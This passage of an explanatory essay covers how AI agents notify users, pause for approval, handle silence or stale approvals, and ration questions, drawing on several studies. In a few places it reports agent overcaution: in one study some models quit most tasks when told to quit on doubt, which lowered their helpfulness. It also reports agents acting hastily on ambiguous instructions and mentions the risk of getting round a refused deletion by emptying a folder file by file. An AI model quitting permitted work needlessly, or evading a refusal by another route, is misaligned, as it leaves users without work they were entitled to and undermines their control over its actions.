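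The software doesn't send a notification while the user is typing in the connected terminal (the text window where Claude Code runs) or has it in focus. With extra setup, it can also skip notifications whenever the user is at the computer. Anthropic warns that an iPhone's focus modes can suppress these notifications and that battery-saving settings on Android can delay them. An agent therefore can't assume that a notification it sent has arrived.

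ChatGPT users can receive notifications about scheduled tasks by push, email or both, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. If an action requires approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it. OpenAI says users of ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, decide when the agent should check in and when it needs their approval.

Users have complained that they miss approval requests from OpenAI's agents. In *Codex approval requests should trigger mobile push notifications*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user says the approval button can appear small and low on the screen, with nothing obvious to show that the task is waiting. Another user, in *Push Notifications for Permission Requests During Remote Sessions*, describes sessions that stall because nobody has seen the request. OpenAI may have changed this since, but the posts show how an agent can stop for approval without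 the user noticing.

Users of Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the terminal, can answer its questions and approve or deny its permission requests from a phone (GitHub, *Remote control for Copilot CLI sessions now generally available*, 2026). In July, GitHub (2026) added live notifications that show a session's status and whether it needs input. These are a useful middle option because a user can glance at the phone and see that the agent is waiting without opening an app.

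Users can install add-ons that let an agent phone them. OpenClaw's *Voice Call (plugin)* (2026) describes one that lets the personal agent OpenClaw start and end calls with its user, either to deliver a notification or to hold a conversation. *AgentComms* (2026) is a similar add-on for Claude Code, Amazon's Kiro and Google's Gemini command-line agent. It calls the user when the agent has finished, is stuck or needs a decision, and it can also send messages through Discord, Telegram or WhatsApp. A finished task rarely justifies a call, so most users would be better off with a message.

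Anthropic's and OpenAI's guides to these notifications don't give reply rates, and the players in McFarlane's study were responding to a game rather than an agent. A developer could find out which channel works best by randomly assigning routine questions to a note, a message or a call, then recording how quickly people answered, whether they later changed their answers, and how much the interruption bothered them.

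### A request that fits on a lock screen

A phone notification typically shows who sent it, a short summary and the time. "I have a question about the bid" uses up that space without asking anything. The agent could write this instead:

"Hafen bid: add the 3-year warranty for $1,900? Reply by 16:15. Without a reply, I'll call."

The user can see which task it concerns, what the choice is, what it costs, how long they have, and what will happen if they do nothing. Naming the task matters most to people running several agents. Buttons for "Add", "Leave out" and "Show me the bid" would let the user answer with one tap or check the bid first.

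Some decisions can't be explained in two lines. If the user needs to compare two contracts, the agent should give the deadline and the time required: "Please choose between two contracts by Thursday. Allow 15 minutes." The user can then pick a time to do it, which is the main advantage of a negotiated interruption.

An approval has to apply to one exact action. Suppose the agent asks to buy ten licenses for $900, the price rises to $1,400, and the user then taps "Approve" on the old notification. The software should reject that approval and ask again with the new price. It should also cancel requests after their deadlines, so that nobody approves a purchase that no longer makes sense.

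Other people may see notifications on a locked phone. For a sensitive matter, the notification can show only "Approve a payroll change?" until the user unlocks the phone to see the name and salary. This makes the request slower to answer, but it helps keep colleagues from reading an employee's salary on a phone left on a desk.

### What can go wrong on a call

A user on the phone has to decide from what they hear. They may hear "fifty percent" as "fifteen percent", and if they're driving, they can't look over a contract. They may also agree to something just to end the call. If an agent accepts a user's decision by voice, it should repeat the amount and the recipient before acting.

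The agent may also be talking to the wrong person, because a partner or colleague can pick up the phone. Incoming calls carry the same risk. According to a later version of its guide, OpenClaw turns incoming calls off by default, and the user can allow them from listed numbers. That stops casual callers, but fraudsters can fake a caller's number and use software to imitate a person's voice.

A fraudster can also pretend to be the agent. Someone used to calls from a synthetic voice may not be suspicious of another that asks for a security code. They also can't rely on recognizing the voice, as they might with a person they know, because the fake agent may sound exactly like the real one.

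Replies through an app are easier to verify. An optional Anthropic setting, still in beta, accepts Remote Control only from devices the user has enrolled. The user must also have signed in within the past 18 hours or confirm their presence, for example with their face or fingerprint. This makes it much harder for a stranger to approve something, though the user can still approve a request carelessly.

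An agent can call to get the user's attention, then have the user make the decision in the app. In the call, it would say only that a request about the bid is waiting and needs an answer by 16:35. The user would open the app without following a link and read the details there. If a fraudster copied the call, the user would open the real app and find no request.

This takes longer, so the agent has to allow for it when it calculates the latest moment to call. It also fails if the user is driving. The agent could reasonably accept a spoken answer about the warranty, since its user has already authorized the bid, but it should not accept one for a payment to a new supplier.

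## Pausing, and what to do when no answer comes

An agent can message its user, call, and try a colleague, and still have no answer when time runs out, so it should decide in advance what it will do in that case. While it waits, it has to decide how much of its work to stop. It must also be able to resume the task hours or days later, perhaps after the computer it runs on has restarted.

### How much to stop

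An agent that needs an answer has four ways to stop:

- Hold one action and carry on with everything else. In a tutorial from Cloudflare, a company that sells internet infrastructure and tools for building agents, an agent searches a collection of documents freely but waits for approval each time it wants to add one.
- Pause a branch, meaning every step that depends on the answer. An agent that doesn't know whether a bid includes a longer warranty can leave the price blank and still fill in the company's details.
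- Stop everything until the answer comes.
- Give up, which means ending the task and reporting how far it got.

An agent should usually pause only as much of its work as safety requires. But if it discovers that the database it has been editing is the live one and not a test copy, it should stop everything, because the rest of its plan depends on the same mistake. Giving up makes sense when no answer could rescue the task, such as when the deadline for a bid has passed.

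### What happens when agents may quit

Agents tend to keep going unless someone tells them when to stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 144 tasks that involved sensitive tools, such as those for banking, medical records and door locks. A language model simulated the tools, so the agents could do no real harm. Each instruction was harmless but left out important information, and the simulator created situations in which acting hastily would do damage.

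The models worked under three prompts. One didn't mention quitting, and another said only that the agent could quit at any time. The strictest required the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely, unless it had a safe action available or could safely find out more.

In one task, a user asked an agent to send their entire Bitcoin balance to the address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. When the prompt didn't mention quitting, the agent used the first address. When the agent was told it could quit, it recognized the ambiguity but still used the first address. Under the strict prompt, it stopped and asked which address the user meant.

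These are the results without any mention of quitting and with the strict prompt, on scales from 0 to 3:

| Model | Tasks quit under strict prompt | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.77 |
| Average of all 12 | 25% | 0.78 → 1.18 | 1.00 → 0.97 |

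On average, safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03, but these averages include several models that hardly ever quit. Among the five models that quit more than a quarter of their tasks, safety rose by 0.73 and helpfulness fell by 0.15, or about 14%.

Part of the safety gain also comes from the scoring. An agent got full marks for safety if it did nothing risky, so one that quit every task immediately would have scored 3. Most of the agents scored only about 1 for helpfulness to begin with, so quitting could not lower that score much. Needless quitting would reduce helpfulness more on ordinary tasks, which a good agent usually completes.

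A prompt that told the agent when to quit raised safety more than twice as much as one that only permitted quitting, which raised it by 0.17 on average. Bonagiri and colleagues call quitting a coarse tool and suggest that agents learn to choose between asking a question, requesting permission and ending the task. In the Bitcoin example, the agent should hold the withdrawal and wait for the reply.

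### Finding work that is safe to continue

While an agent waits, it can continue with a step if the step would be the same whatever the user answers and somebody could reverse it. To check the first condition, the agent can go through the likely answers and work out what it would do after each. A step also fails if it uses the result of another step that depends on the answer.

For the agent that found 400 possible duplicates among a firm's customer records, the remaining steps might look like this:

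| Step | Same whatever the answer? | Reversible? | Continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the other records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draft a guide for staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report the number of customers to the accountant | No | No | No |
| Cancel the old program's subscription | Yes | No | No |

Waiting makes sense even though the subscription has nothing to do with duplicates, because a reply can go beyond the question. The user might look at the 400 records, decide that the new program is unsuitable and call off the move.

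The agent can also prepare for more than one answer. In the earlier example of a bid due at 17:00, once the agent knew about the warranty, it needed 25 minutes to recalculate the price and upload the documents. If recalculating takes 15 of those minutes, the agent could work out both prices while it waits and accept an answer as late as 16:50 instead of 16:35.

### Reaching a stable state first

Stopping instantly can do more harm than continuing for a few minutes. Suppose an agent is moving 6,000 customers to a new program in batches of 500. For each batch, it creates the new records, checks them and then archives the old ones. At midnight, both programs invoice every active customer they contain. If the agent stops after creating a batch's new records but before archiving the old ones, and is still paused at midnight, those 500 customers will each get two invoices.

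A question comes up after the agent has created 300 of the new records in batch four but before it has archived any of the old ones. If it stops there and the user doesn't reply until the next morning, 300 customers will receive two invoices each.

The agent should first reach a stable state, one that other people and programs can work with correctly even if nobody ever answers. It could finish the batch or delete the 300 new records. Either way, each customer would be active in only one program. The agent could also leave a note saying where it stopped.

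Whether the agent should undo a partly finished batch or finish it before pausing depends on the question. If the agent doubts that the new program stores tax numbers correctly, it should delete the new records, because finishing the batch would spread the fault. If the question is about customers in batch nine, it should finish the current batch. But if the agent itself is doing the damage, such as by deleting the wrong records, it should stop at once.

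Going back is possible only if the developer has provided a way to undo each step. Cloudflare's *Create a durable Code Mode runtime* shows how to do this in Code Mode, an experimental system in which the model writes a short program that calls its tools. In the example, the agent needs approval to create a note, and the developer supplies a second function that deletes it.

According to Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, a rollback runs the undo function of each completed step that has one, in reverse order. Steps without one, such as sending an email, stay in place. If one undo function fails, the system still tries the rest. A rollback can therefore undo only some of the steps, and the result may be no more stable than the state before the rollback.

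Users may also think that rejecting an action undoes the steps before it. In Code Mode, a rejection ends the run but leaves those steps in place. A request to approve the fifth step of a migration should therefore include a warning that the first four will remain if the user refuses. Asking before a batch starts is simpler, because there is nothing to undo.

### How a pause survives a restart

If an agent's program simply waited for a reply, a crash or a software update would erase its place in the task. Developers use a durable pause instead, which stores everything needed to continue. AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to the apps people use them through, sets out rules for this in AG-UI's *Interrupts*. In outline, a durable pause works as follows:

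1. The agent saves its state. Under AG-UI's rules, it must send out its messages and working data before it announces the pause.
2. It sends a request with a unique identifier. The request can also include an expiry time and the form the answer should take, such as yes or no.
3. It waits without running. An AG-UI run ends at this point, and the answer starts a new one. Restate's *Approvals with Pause & Resume* describes a similar system, which stores a placeholder for the answer and frees the computer for other work.
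4. The software matches the reply to the request by its identifier. If the same reply arrives twice, the second copy must do no harm, so a user who taps "Approve" twice doesn't pay an invoice twice. A newer version of the AG-UI page also allows a reply to carry a signature proving that nobody altered the person's decision.
5. The agent checks that the facts behind the request are still true.
6. It resumes the task.

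The fifth step is the easiest to overlook, because software can restore an agent's saved state exactly even when the situation has changed. When a user approves an action in Code Mode, the program runs again from the beginning, but the system supplies the recorded results of finished steps instead of repeating them. In the earlier example of the ten licenses, a program that looked up the price before the pause would get $900 again, even though the seller had since raised it to $1,400.

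A developer can put the check inside the purchase function, which runs for the first time after the approval. The function would look up the current price and pay only if it is no higher than the user approved. Cloudflare also lets developers mark some lookups to run again. If a new price then changed the details of the purchase, the program would no longer match its record, and the system would end the run with an error, which is inconvenient but much better than an unapproved payment.

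AG-UI's rules also make it harder to pause only one branch. A reply must address every open request from a run, and the user can't give the agent new input in that conversation until all of them are addressed. If three emails await approval and the user has decided on two, all three wait until the user decides on the third or cancels it. A developer who wants independent work to continue should run it in a separate conversation.

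### What silence should mean

Designers can choose among five defaults for a request that nobody answers:

| Default | What the agent does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed on the best guess | Acts, and reports its assumption | Low risk, at any urgency, if the agent lacks information and not permission |
| Expire | Drops the request, leaves the decision open and may ask again | High risk, low urgency |
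| Pass to someone else | Asks another person who has the authority to decide | High risk, high urgency |
| Take the safest option | Does whatever would cause least harm if it were wrong | High risk, high urgency, if nobody else answers and the user has authorized that option |
| Refuse | Treats silence as a "no" and continues without the action | Any action that requires approval, once waiting is no longer possible |

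The safest action can differ from the one the agent thinks the user wants, and it isn't always to do nothing. Suppose a software contract will renew tonight for $12,000, and the agent is 70% sure that its user wants to keep the software. If the agent lets the contract renew, there is a 30% chance that this wastes the money, an expected loss of $3,600. If the agent cancels and the firm can withdraw the cancellation within two weeks for $50 in staff time, the expected cost is only 0.7 × $50 = $35. With these numbers, canceling is far safer, even though the user probably wants to keep the software.

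The agent still needs its user's authority to cancel. Writing "I'll cancel unless I hear from you by six" doesn't give it that authority, because the user may never see the message. Such a deadline is legitimate if the user agreed to the arrangement beforehand.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* includes sample code for expense claims that sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24. The request times out after seven days, and the developer can choose whether the software then escalates again or rejects the claim. These times are reasonable for expenses but too long for a bid due this afternoon. A designer should set the times by working backward from the deadline, as when deciding when to call.

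Cloudflare also shows how to require approval from several people. If each of two managers has an independent 80% chance of answering in time, both will do so only 64% of the time. Designers tend to require a second approver for the most dangerous actions, so those requests are the most likely to time out, and they need a carefully chosen default.

An agent should be able to tell a refusal caused by silence from a real one. Zap, a software library for building agents, automatically rejects a request that times out, gives the agent the reason, and lets it continue. Without the reason, the agent might abandon a plan its user would have liked. Either kind of refusal should cover other ways of achieving the same effect. For example, an agent that can't get approval to delete a folder shouldn't empty it one file at a time.

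AG-UI's *Interrupts and Resume*, a draft of the protocol's next version, would stop software from ignoring an unanswered request. Nobody can answer a request after it expires, but a person or program must explicitly mark it as abandoned before the conversation can continue, and leaving it out of the reply isn't enough. The draft doesn't set a default for what happens to the work after that, and leaves the decision to each agent's developer.

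### Approvals that have gone stale

An approval is stale if it no longer fits the situation in which it would take effect. The simplest case is a reply that arrives after the agent has finished or abandoned the task. In Code Mode, a late approval can't resume a run that has been completed, rejected or rolled back. Under AG-UI's current rules, a reply after the expiry time produces an error. The app should show that error to the user, who may otherwise believe, for example, that a payment went through.

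A paused run in Code Mode doesn't expire by itself. The developer has to schedule a regular cleanup that marks old paused runs as rejected. Without it, someone clearing out their notifications could approve a three-week-old request and trigger the action.

The software may also change during a long pause. If a developer reorders a list of shipping options, a stored answer of "option 2" could select the wrong one. TanStack, a maker of tools for web developers, guards against a related problem by computing a digital fingerprint of the answer format it sends out. The server checks, when preparing the request, that this format matches the one it will use to validate the reply.

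How long an approval should last depends on how quickly the facts change. Suppose there is a 2% chance each hour that a customer changes an order, and carrying out the old order would cost $300. After ten hours, the chance of a change is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, so acting on the approval would cost about $55 on average. If asking again costs $10, the agent should ask once the chance of a change passes $10 ÷ $300, or 3.3%, which happens after about an hour and 40 minutes.

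That calculation applies only if the agent can't look up the order. If it can, it should check the order just before acting, however recent the approval is, and ask again only if something relevant has changed. An expiry time replaces this check when the agent can't see the relevant facts, and is a useful backup when the agent might overlook one.

### Absorbing an answer that comes late

When an agent has proceeded on its best guess, a late reply arrives as a new instruction in the middle of its work. InterruptBench, the benchmark Zou and colleagues built for their web tasks, imitates this situation. In its main experiment, six models received the message 60% of the way through.

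The messages were of three kinds. An addition supplied a missing detail, a revision corrected a mistake in the request, and a retraction removed a requirement. Without the message, most models almost never succeeded on revision tasks. They did better without it on retraction tasks, where it mainly helped them finish sooner. A late answer is therefore most valuable when it corrects something the agent has assumed.

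For additions, Zou and colleagues compared each run with one in which the same model never received the message:

| Model | Succeeded only with the message | Succeeded only without it | Change in text generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 1 | +8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55 | 4 | +22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52 | 3 | +44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 35 | 5 | +20% |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 2 | +13% |
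| Mistral Large 3 | 27 | 5 | +3% |

The message turned failure into success 271 times and success into failure 20 times, and some of those 20 may be chance differences between runs. But the best model, Opus, still completed only about 55% of the 165 tasks with the message. The comparison runs never had the missing detail, so they can't show how many of the remaining failures happened because the model handled the message badly and how many because the task was too hard anyway.

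Zou and colleagues also split the missing information across as many as three messages. Opus succeeded on 21% of tasks after one message, 36% after two and 42% after all three, while Mistral rose only from 12% to 14%. An agent that had received one message still lacked the facts in the other two, so these figures don't mean that more interruptions are better. Zou and colleagues interpret a small fall in DeepSeek's score after the third message as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the difference is a single task.

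Most successful runs reached their goal within about ten actions of the message, and further actions added little. Runs that failed both with and without the message usually produced more text after receiving it. If an agent is still struggling about ten actions after a late answer, it may do better to pause again than to keep trying.

An agent can also accept an answer but keep using the old information, like the one that left an outdated starting point in a map's search box. Before resuming, it should list the steps that relied on its guess and redo or check each one. This is much easier if it recorded the guess when making it.

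## Spacing questions over a long task

An agent can judge each question sensibly and still interrupt its user too often over a day. Suppose it has ten questions, each answer is worth about $12, and a message costs the user $10. Judged separately, all ten questions are worth asking. But if each interruption tires the user and adds $1 to the cost of the next, the third question only breaks even and the tenth costs $19. The agent should ask only two or three, so it has to choose which.

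The chance of a mistake also grows with each step. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time may have no reason to ask the user to check any one step. But its chance of getting ten in a row right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A user who checks only after the last step will probably find a mistake, possibly with several more steps built on it.

### How people track down an agent's mistake

Zhou and colleagues built a model for placing checkpoints after watching what people do when an agent goes wrong. The eight people in their first study each supervised five tasks, and they usually went through the same four stages:

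1. They confirmed the result by comparing the final screen with what they wanted.
2. If something was wrong, they diagnosed it by going back to the beginning and looking through the steps until they found the first error.
3. They corrected the agent by telling it how to fix the mistake.
4. The agent redid its work from that step onward while they waited.

Of the 40 runs, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. In five runs, people failed to identify an error, sometimes because it was debatable, as when the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. In two others, people downloaded a faulty spreadsheet and fixed it themselves because the errors were minor.

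When checks are further apart, the person has more steps to look through and more work to redo if the agent made a mistake. Checking more often takes more time, even when the agent has done nothing wrong. Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end, but one also said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

### Working out where to check

The model looks for the schedule that takes the least time on average. Starting from the last step the user has verified, it calculates the expected time to finish the task if the next check comes at a given later step:

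expected time = time to check
\+ probability that every step since the last check is right × expected time from the new checkpoint
\+ sum over each step that could contain the first error of [probability that it does × (diagnosis + correction + redoing + expected time from the step before the error)]

Zhou and colleagues leave out the correction time when comparing schedules, because the user has to explain each error whenever they find it.

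In the formula, the time to finish from one checkpoint depends on the time to finish from the next. Dynamic programming solves this by working backward from the end, where there is always a check. The program calculates the time to finish from the second-to-last step. Then, for each earlier step, it tries every possible next checkpoint and records the one that gives the shortest time. A 16-step task has 32,768 possible schedules, but the program only has to evaluate 136 pairs of a starting step and a next checkpoint.

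In the paper's five-step example, the agent gets each of the last two steps right 85% of the time. Checking, inspecting a step during diagnosis, and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Suppose the user has just verified step 3 and the agent is deciding whether to ask for a check at step 4 or only at step 5.

It first needs the expected time from a verified step 4. The user checks step 5. If it is wrong, they inspect it, the agent redoes it, and they check again:

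time from step 4 = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + time from step 4) = 1.53

Now suppose the agent skips the check at step 4. There is a 15% chance that step 4 is wrong, in which case the user inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and they are back at step 3. There is a 0.85 × 0.15 = 12.75% chance that only step 5 is wrong, in which case the user inspects two steps and the agent redoes one:

checking only at step 5 = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + time from step 3) + 0.1275 × (2 + 1 + 1.53) = 2.39

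The "time from step 3" is itself 2.39, because the agent would follow the same plan again. If the agent asks for a check at step 4 instead:

checking at step 4 = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + 2.39) = 2.96

The agent should skip the check at step 4, which is also what Zhou and colleagues choose. Checking there wastes one unit of time if both steps are right, which happens 72% of the time, but saves redoing step 5 if step 4 is wrong, which happens 15% of the time. If only step 5 is wrong, the two plans take equally long. With these success rates, the check at step 4 is worthwhile only if redoing a step takes at least 4.8 times as long as checking one.

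### How often is often enough

The schedule depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. In simulations of a 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues found that the model put a check after nearly every step when the agent was right 70% of the time or less. When the agent was right 99% of the time, only the final check remained. When four steps in the middle were much less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered around them.

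They also simulated agents that asked for checks at random steps. These agents were slow when checks were very rare or very frequent, but at the best frequency they took only slightly longer than agents following the model's schedule. A designer who gets the number of checks about right can therefore expect most of the benefit without calculating exactly where to place them, at least in tasks whose steps are similar.

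An agent can update its estimate of its own reliability as it works. It might start with 18 successes and 2 failures from earlier tests, an estimate of 90%. After ten more successful steps, the estimate would be 28 out of 30, or 93%, and the agent would ask the user to check its work less often. One participant compared this to trusting a new employee with more after seeing them do good work. But the estimate depends on the user checking carefully. If the user approves a faulty step out of habit, the agent counts it as a success and asks for fewer checks.

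People can also underestimate how often they need to check an agent's work. Many participants thought filling a shopping cart was trivial and wanted to check only at the end, but the agent often failed at it.

### Testing the checkpoints on people

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images or played the cooking game *Overcooked*. Each person did every kind of task twice with different content, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. The researchers put an error at the same position in both versions.

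| Task | Steps | Assumed accuracy per step | Chance of a flawless run | Time, check at end | Time, with checkpoints | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 34% | 273 s | 225 s | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 32% | 233 s | 216 s | 7.5% |
| *Overcooked* | 16 | 93% | 31% | 314 s | 265 s | 15.6% |

Across the three tasks, the checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.54%, from about 265 seconds to 229. Participants spent more time checking in total, but each check took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to review. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) said they preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks had disrupted them.

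Nearly all the benefit of checkpoints came from catching early errors. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the mistake was near the start and by about 2% when it was in the middle. They added 4.5% when it was near the end, because the earlier checks had found nothing. This agrees with the evidence that an agent should settle the goal of a task before doing work that depends on it.

The average saving probably overstates the saving in ordinary use. Every run in the comparison contained an error, but under the model's assumptions about a third of runs would have none. In those runs, the extra checks could only add time. The simulated agent always took the same time and failed in a scripted way, so the experiment also provides little evidence of how well the model would do if its estimates of accuracy were wrong.

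A bigger difference from most of the earlier examples is that these participants sat watching the screen. Waiting for the agent took up 78% of their time, so they lost a lot of time when it redid steps and only seconds to each check. A user in a meeting hardly notices the agent redoing a step but loses several minutes to each check. In the five-step example, if a check at step 4 took ten minutes of the user's time, redoing step 5 would have to take nearly an hour of it before the check was worthwhile. An agent working for an absent user should therefore space its checks much further apart than in the experiment, or schedule them for when the user will be free anyway.

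The formula also assumes that users catch every error they check for and that the agent can redo any step that went wrong. It measures the harm from a mistake only in time. If an agent emailed the wrong customer at step 6, it could "redo" the step in ten seconds by sending another email, and the model would count no further harm. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. A designer could fix those checkpoints first and use the model to place the others between them. Since the user has to stop at a mandatory checkpoint anyway, reviewing earlier work there adds little interruption.

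### What a question costs the user

Checkpoints suit work that the user can inspect. For questions, a designer can instead set an interruption budget. In their tests of such budgets, Zhang and colleagues wanted to count a pointless or confusing question as more of a burden than a good one, so they gave each question an attention cost:

attention cost = 1 + (1 − readability ÷ 20) + (1 − value ÷ 10)

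An AI judge rates each question's readability from 0 to 20 and its value from 0 to 10. A question gets a high value rating only if the answer isn't already in the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it, and the user can supply it.

Suppose a shop's agent asks a customer who has placed a single order, "Is this the order you mean?" With a readability of 18 and a value of 1, the question costs 1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2 units. "The blue one is sold out. Would you like green, or a refund?" might be just as readable but have a value of 9, so it would cost 1.2 units. (These ratings are invented.)

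To test the measure, two people compared pairs of conversations without seeing the scores. Among pairs with the same number of questions, they judged the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time, excluding ties. Question value accounted for nearly all of the measure's agreement with their judgments. Readability alone predicted those judgments only 57% of the time, so unnecessary questions seem to tire people more than long or clumsy ones. However, the chosen conversations differed much more in question value than in readability, which made an effect of readability harder to detect.

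The two judges were reading transcripts, not being interrupted. The measure also doesn't account for timing, so a question counts the same during lunch as during a presentation. It can help a developer compare two ways of asking, but an agent still needs an estimate of the person's availability to decide when to ask.

### Budgets of one to three questions

Zhang and colleagues tested eight language models on customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company, and on shopping for a customer. Other language models played the customers, who began with a vague request and gave details only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.8 optional questions per task.

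Confirmations and identity checks that the company's rules required did not count toward the budget, but a message that combined a required request with an optional one did.

The last two columns of the table show how much of the unrestricted agents' score the budgeted agents kept, and how much of the improvement from asking questions they kept.

| Budget | Attention cost saved | Total score kept | Gain from asking kept |
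|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 100% | 72% | 0% |
| One | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 94% | 80% |

Agents limited to one question kept 86% of the score, but an agent that asked nothing would have kept 72%. With one question, agents therefore lost half of what they could have gained by asking. The last column is the fairer measure of what agents lose under a budget.

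On average, the questions that unrestricted agents asked beyond a budget of three still added only 1.8 points (out of 100) per unit of attention, compared with 3.5 for an average model's questions overall. The budget therefore suits a user who would give up two points to save one unit of attention, but not one who cares more about the result.

Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on the person's attention by only 16%. The adapted value-of-information method mentioned earlier, which approved or rejected each question, increased that demand by about 4%. The method was lenient, since 82% of the best questions it considered passed its threshold, and in the customer-service tasks an agent could still send a question after two rejections. Its selections were also poor. When Zhang and colleagues combined it with a strict budget for three GPT models, those agents asked about as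 often as agents with the budget alone but scored 4.5 points lower. Because the method scored questions by information gain, this is weak evidence against methods that estimate the result.

Exempting required requests from the budget makes the savings look larger than they are. Agents working under a budget made about 3.7 required requests per task, more than the number of optional questions they asked. If each required request counted as one unit of attention, budgets of one, two and three questions would reduce the total attention used by 38%, 27% and 17%. Designers can't fix this by counting required approvals toward the budget, but they could reduce the number of approvals by letting users give permission in advance.

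### Some models ask better questions

A model that asks more questions does not necessarily raise its score more. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and scored 5.5 points higher than when it asked none. GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions per task and scored 31.9 points higher.

Across all four kinds of task, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained between 7 and 8 points per unit of attention their questions took, and no other model gained more than 3.3. General ability doesn't fully explain the difference. Grok 4.3 had the second-highest score of the eight models when it couldn't ask questions, but ranked sixth in how much it gained from asking them.

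Models that ask well should have larger question budgets. With a unit of attention valued at three points, the best budget was three questions for GPT-6 Astra, two for Grok 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, and one for each of the other five. But choosing a separate budget for each model improved the balance of score and attention by only 0.9 points over giving every model two questions, so a developer who doesn't know how well a model asks won't lose much by starting with two.

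### Reviewing a question before sending it

A budget limits the number of questions without ensuring that the agent spends them well. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a review step that uses a memory of the conversation:

1. The agent drafts a message to the user.
2. A separate model decides whether it is a required request, an answer or an optional question. Only optional questions go to review.
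3. The agent's own model, in a second call, compares the question with everything the user has said so far, a summary of the task, and recent results from tools.
4. It approves the question, replaces it with a better one, or blocks it because the agent already has the answer or could look it up.
5. If a question goes out, the agent has one fewer left.

The memory keeps the user's replies word for word, and the model can add to them but can't rewrite them. It stores the agent's tool results separately, so that the agent doesn't mistake a fact, such as a larger shoe being in stock, for a customer's preference.

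With the same budget, this review cut the demand on the user's attention by a further 13% and lowered the score by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions that the judge rated 4 or below for value, but only 5% of those rated 8 or above. Agents that reviewed their questions without the memory did slightly worse than agents with a plain budget that demanded the same amount of attention. An agent reviewing its own questions needs to know what the user has already said, or it can't recognize a repeated question.

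Review also blocked questions that the agents needed to ask. In the shopping tasks, the reviewer treated the options on a product page as if the customer had already chosen among them, and about 95% of the questions it blocked concerned something the customer hadn't yet revealed. For three models, Zhang and colleagues required the reviewer to give a specific reason for each block, such as the reply that contained the answer, and the average shopping score rose from 40.0 to 45.2. A similar change seemed to lower scores in the retail tasks during development, so they didn't use it there.

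Each shopping customer had about seven unstated requirements. Even with no limit on questions, the agents learned only 31% of these, and with budgets and review, 23%. Measuring only the quality of the questions an agent asks would miss this problem, because it leaves out the questions the agent didn't ask.

### Putting several questions in one message

An agent that groups its questions can ask more of them without interrupting more often. For grouped alerts, such as the three pieces of news in the earlier example, Horvitz and colleagues add up the value of each and subtract the disruption caused by one longer alert. For questions, a designer also has to account for how long the agent holds the earlier ones until the later ones are ready.

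Suppose an agent has questions at 10:00, 10:30 and 11:00. Each interruption costs the user $8 for breaking off work and returning to it, and each answer takes another $2 of their time. Sending three messages costs 3 × $10 = $30. Sending all three questions in one message at 11:00 costs $8 + (3 × $2) = $14, which saves $16. But the first question has then waited an hour and the second half an hour. If each hour a question waits costs $4, the delay costs $6 and the agent should group the questions. If it costs more than about $10.70, the delay costs more than grouping saves.

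Grouping questions can also take more effort than it saves when later questions depend on the answer to an earlier one. An agent preparing a bid might ask whether to include a warranty, how long it should last and which products it should cover. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user doesn't want a warranty, and answering each of the other two questions would take $3 worth of effort. Asking all three together wastes an average of 0.7 × $6 = $4.20. Asking about the warranty first leads to a second interruption 30% of the time, at an average cost of 0.3 × $8 = $2.40, so the agent should ask the first question alone.

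A hard question can delay the answers to easy ones sent in the same message. If two questions take five seconds each and a third requires reading a contract, the user may put off answering all three until the evening. The agent would do better to send the easy questions now and ask the user to set aside time for the contract.

Approval requests are the riskiest questions to group, because a user who can approve twelve actions with one button can easily overlook a dangerous one. An agent can show the requests in one message to avoid extra interruptions, but it should list each irreversible action separately and require a separate decision on it.

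The agents in the budget experiment grouped questions whether or not they had a limit. With a budget of one message, 64% of their messages contained more than one question, compared with 53% without a budget. Grouping did little to get around the budget, since the number of individual questions fell almost as much as the number of messages. But it was much more useful for some tasks than others. In shopping, a single message kept 93% of the gain from asking, because an agent can ask about size, color and price together. In customer service for the shop, the airline and the telecom company, a single message kept between 20% and 35%, probably because the agent often has to act on one answer before it knows what to ask next.

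### When a fixed budget is dangerous

Once an agent in the experiment had used up its budget, the software refused further optional questions and told it to proceed using the information it had, defaults, and its own judgment. That instruction is reasonable for choosing a shirt, but it could do great damage if an agent has used up its budget on three questions about the layout of a report and then begins to suspect that it is editing a live database.

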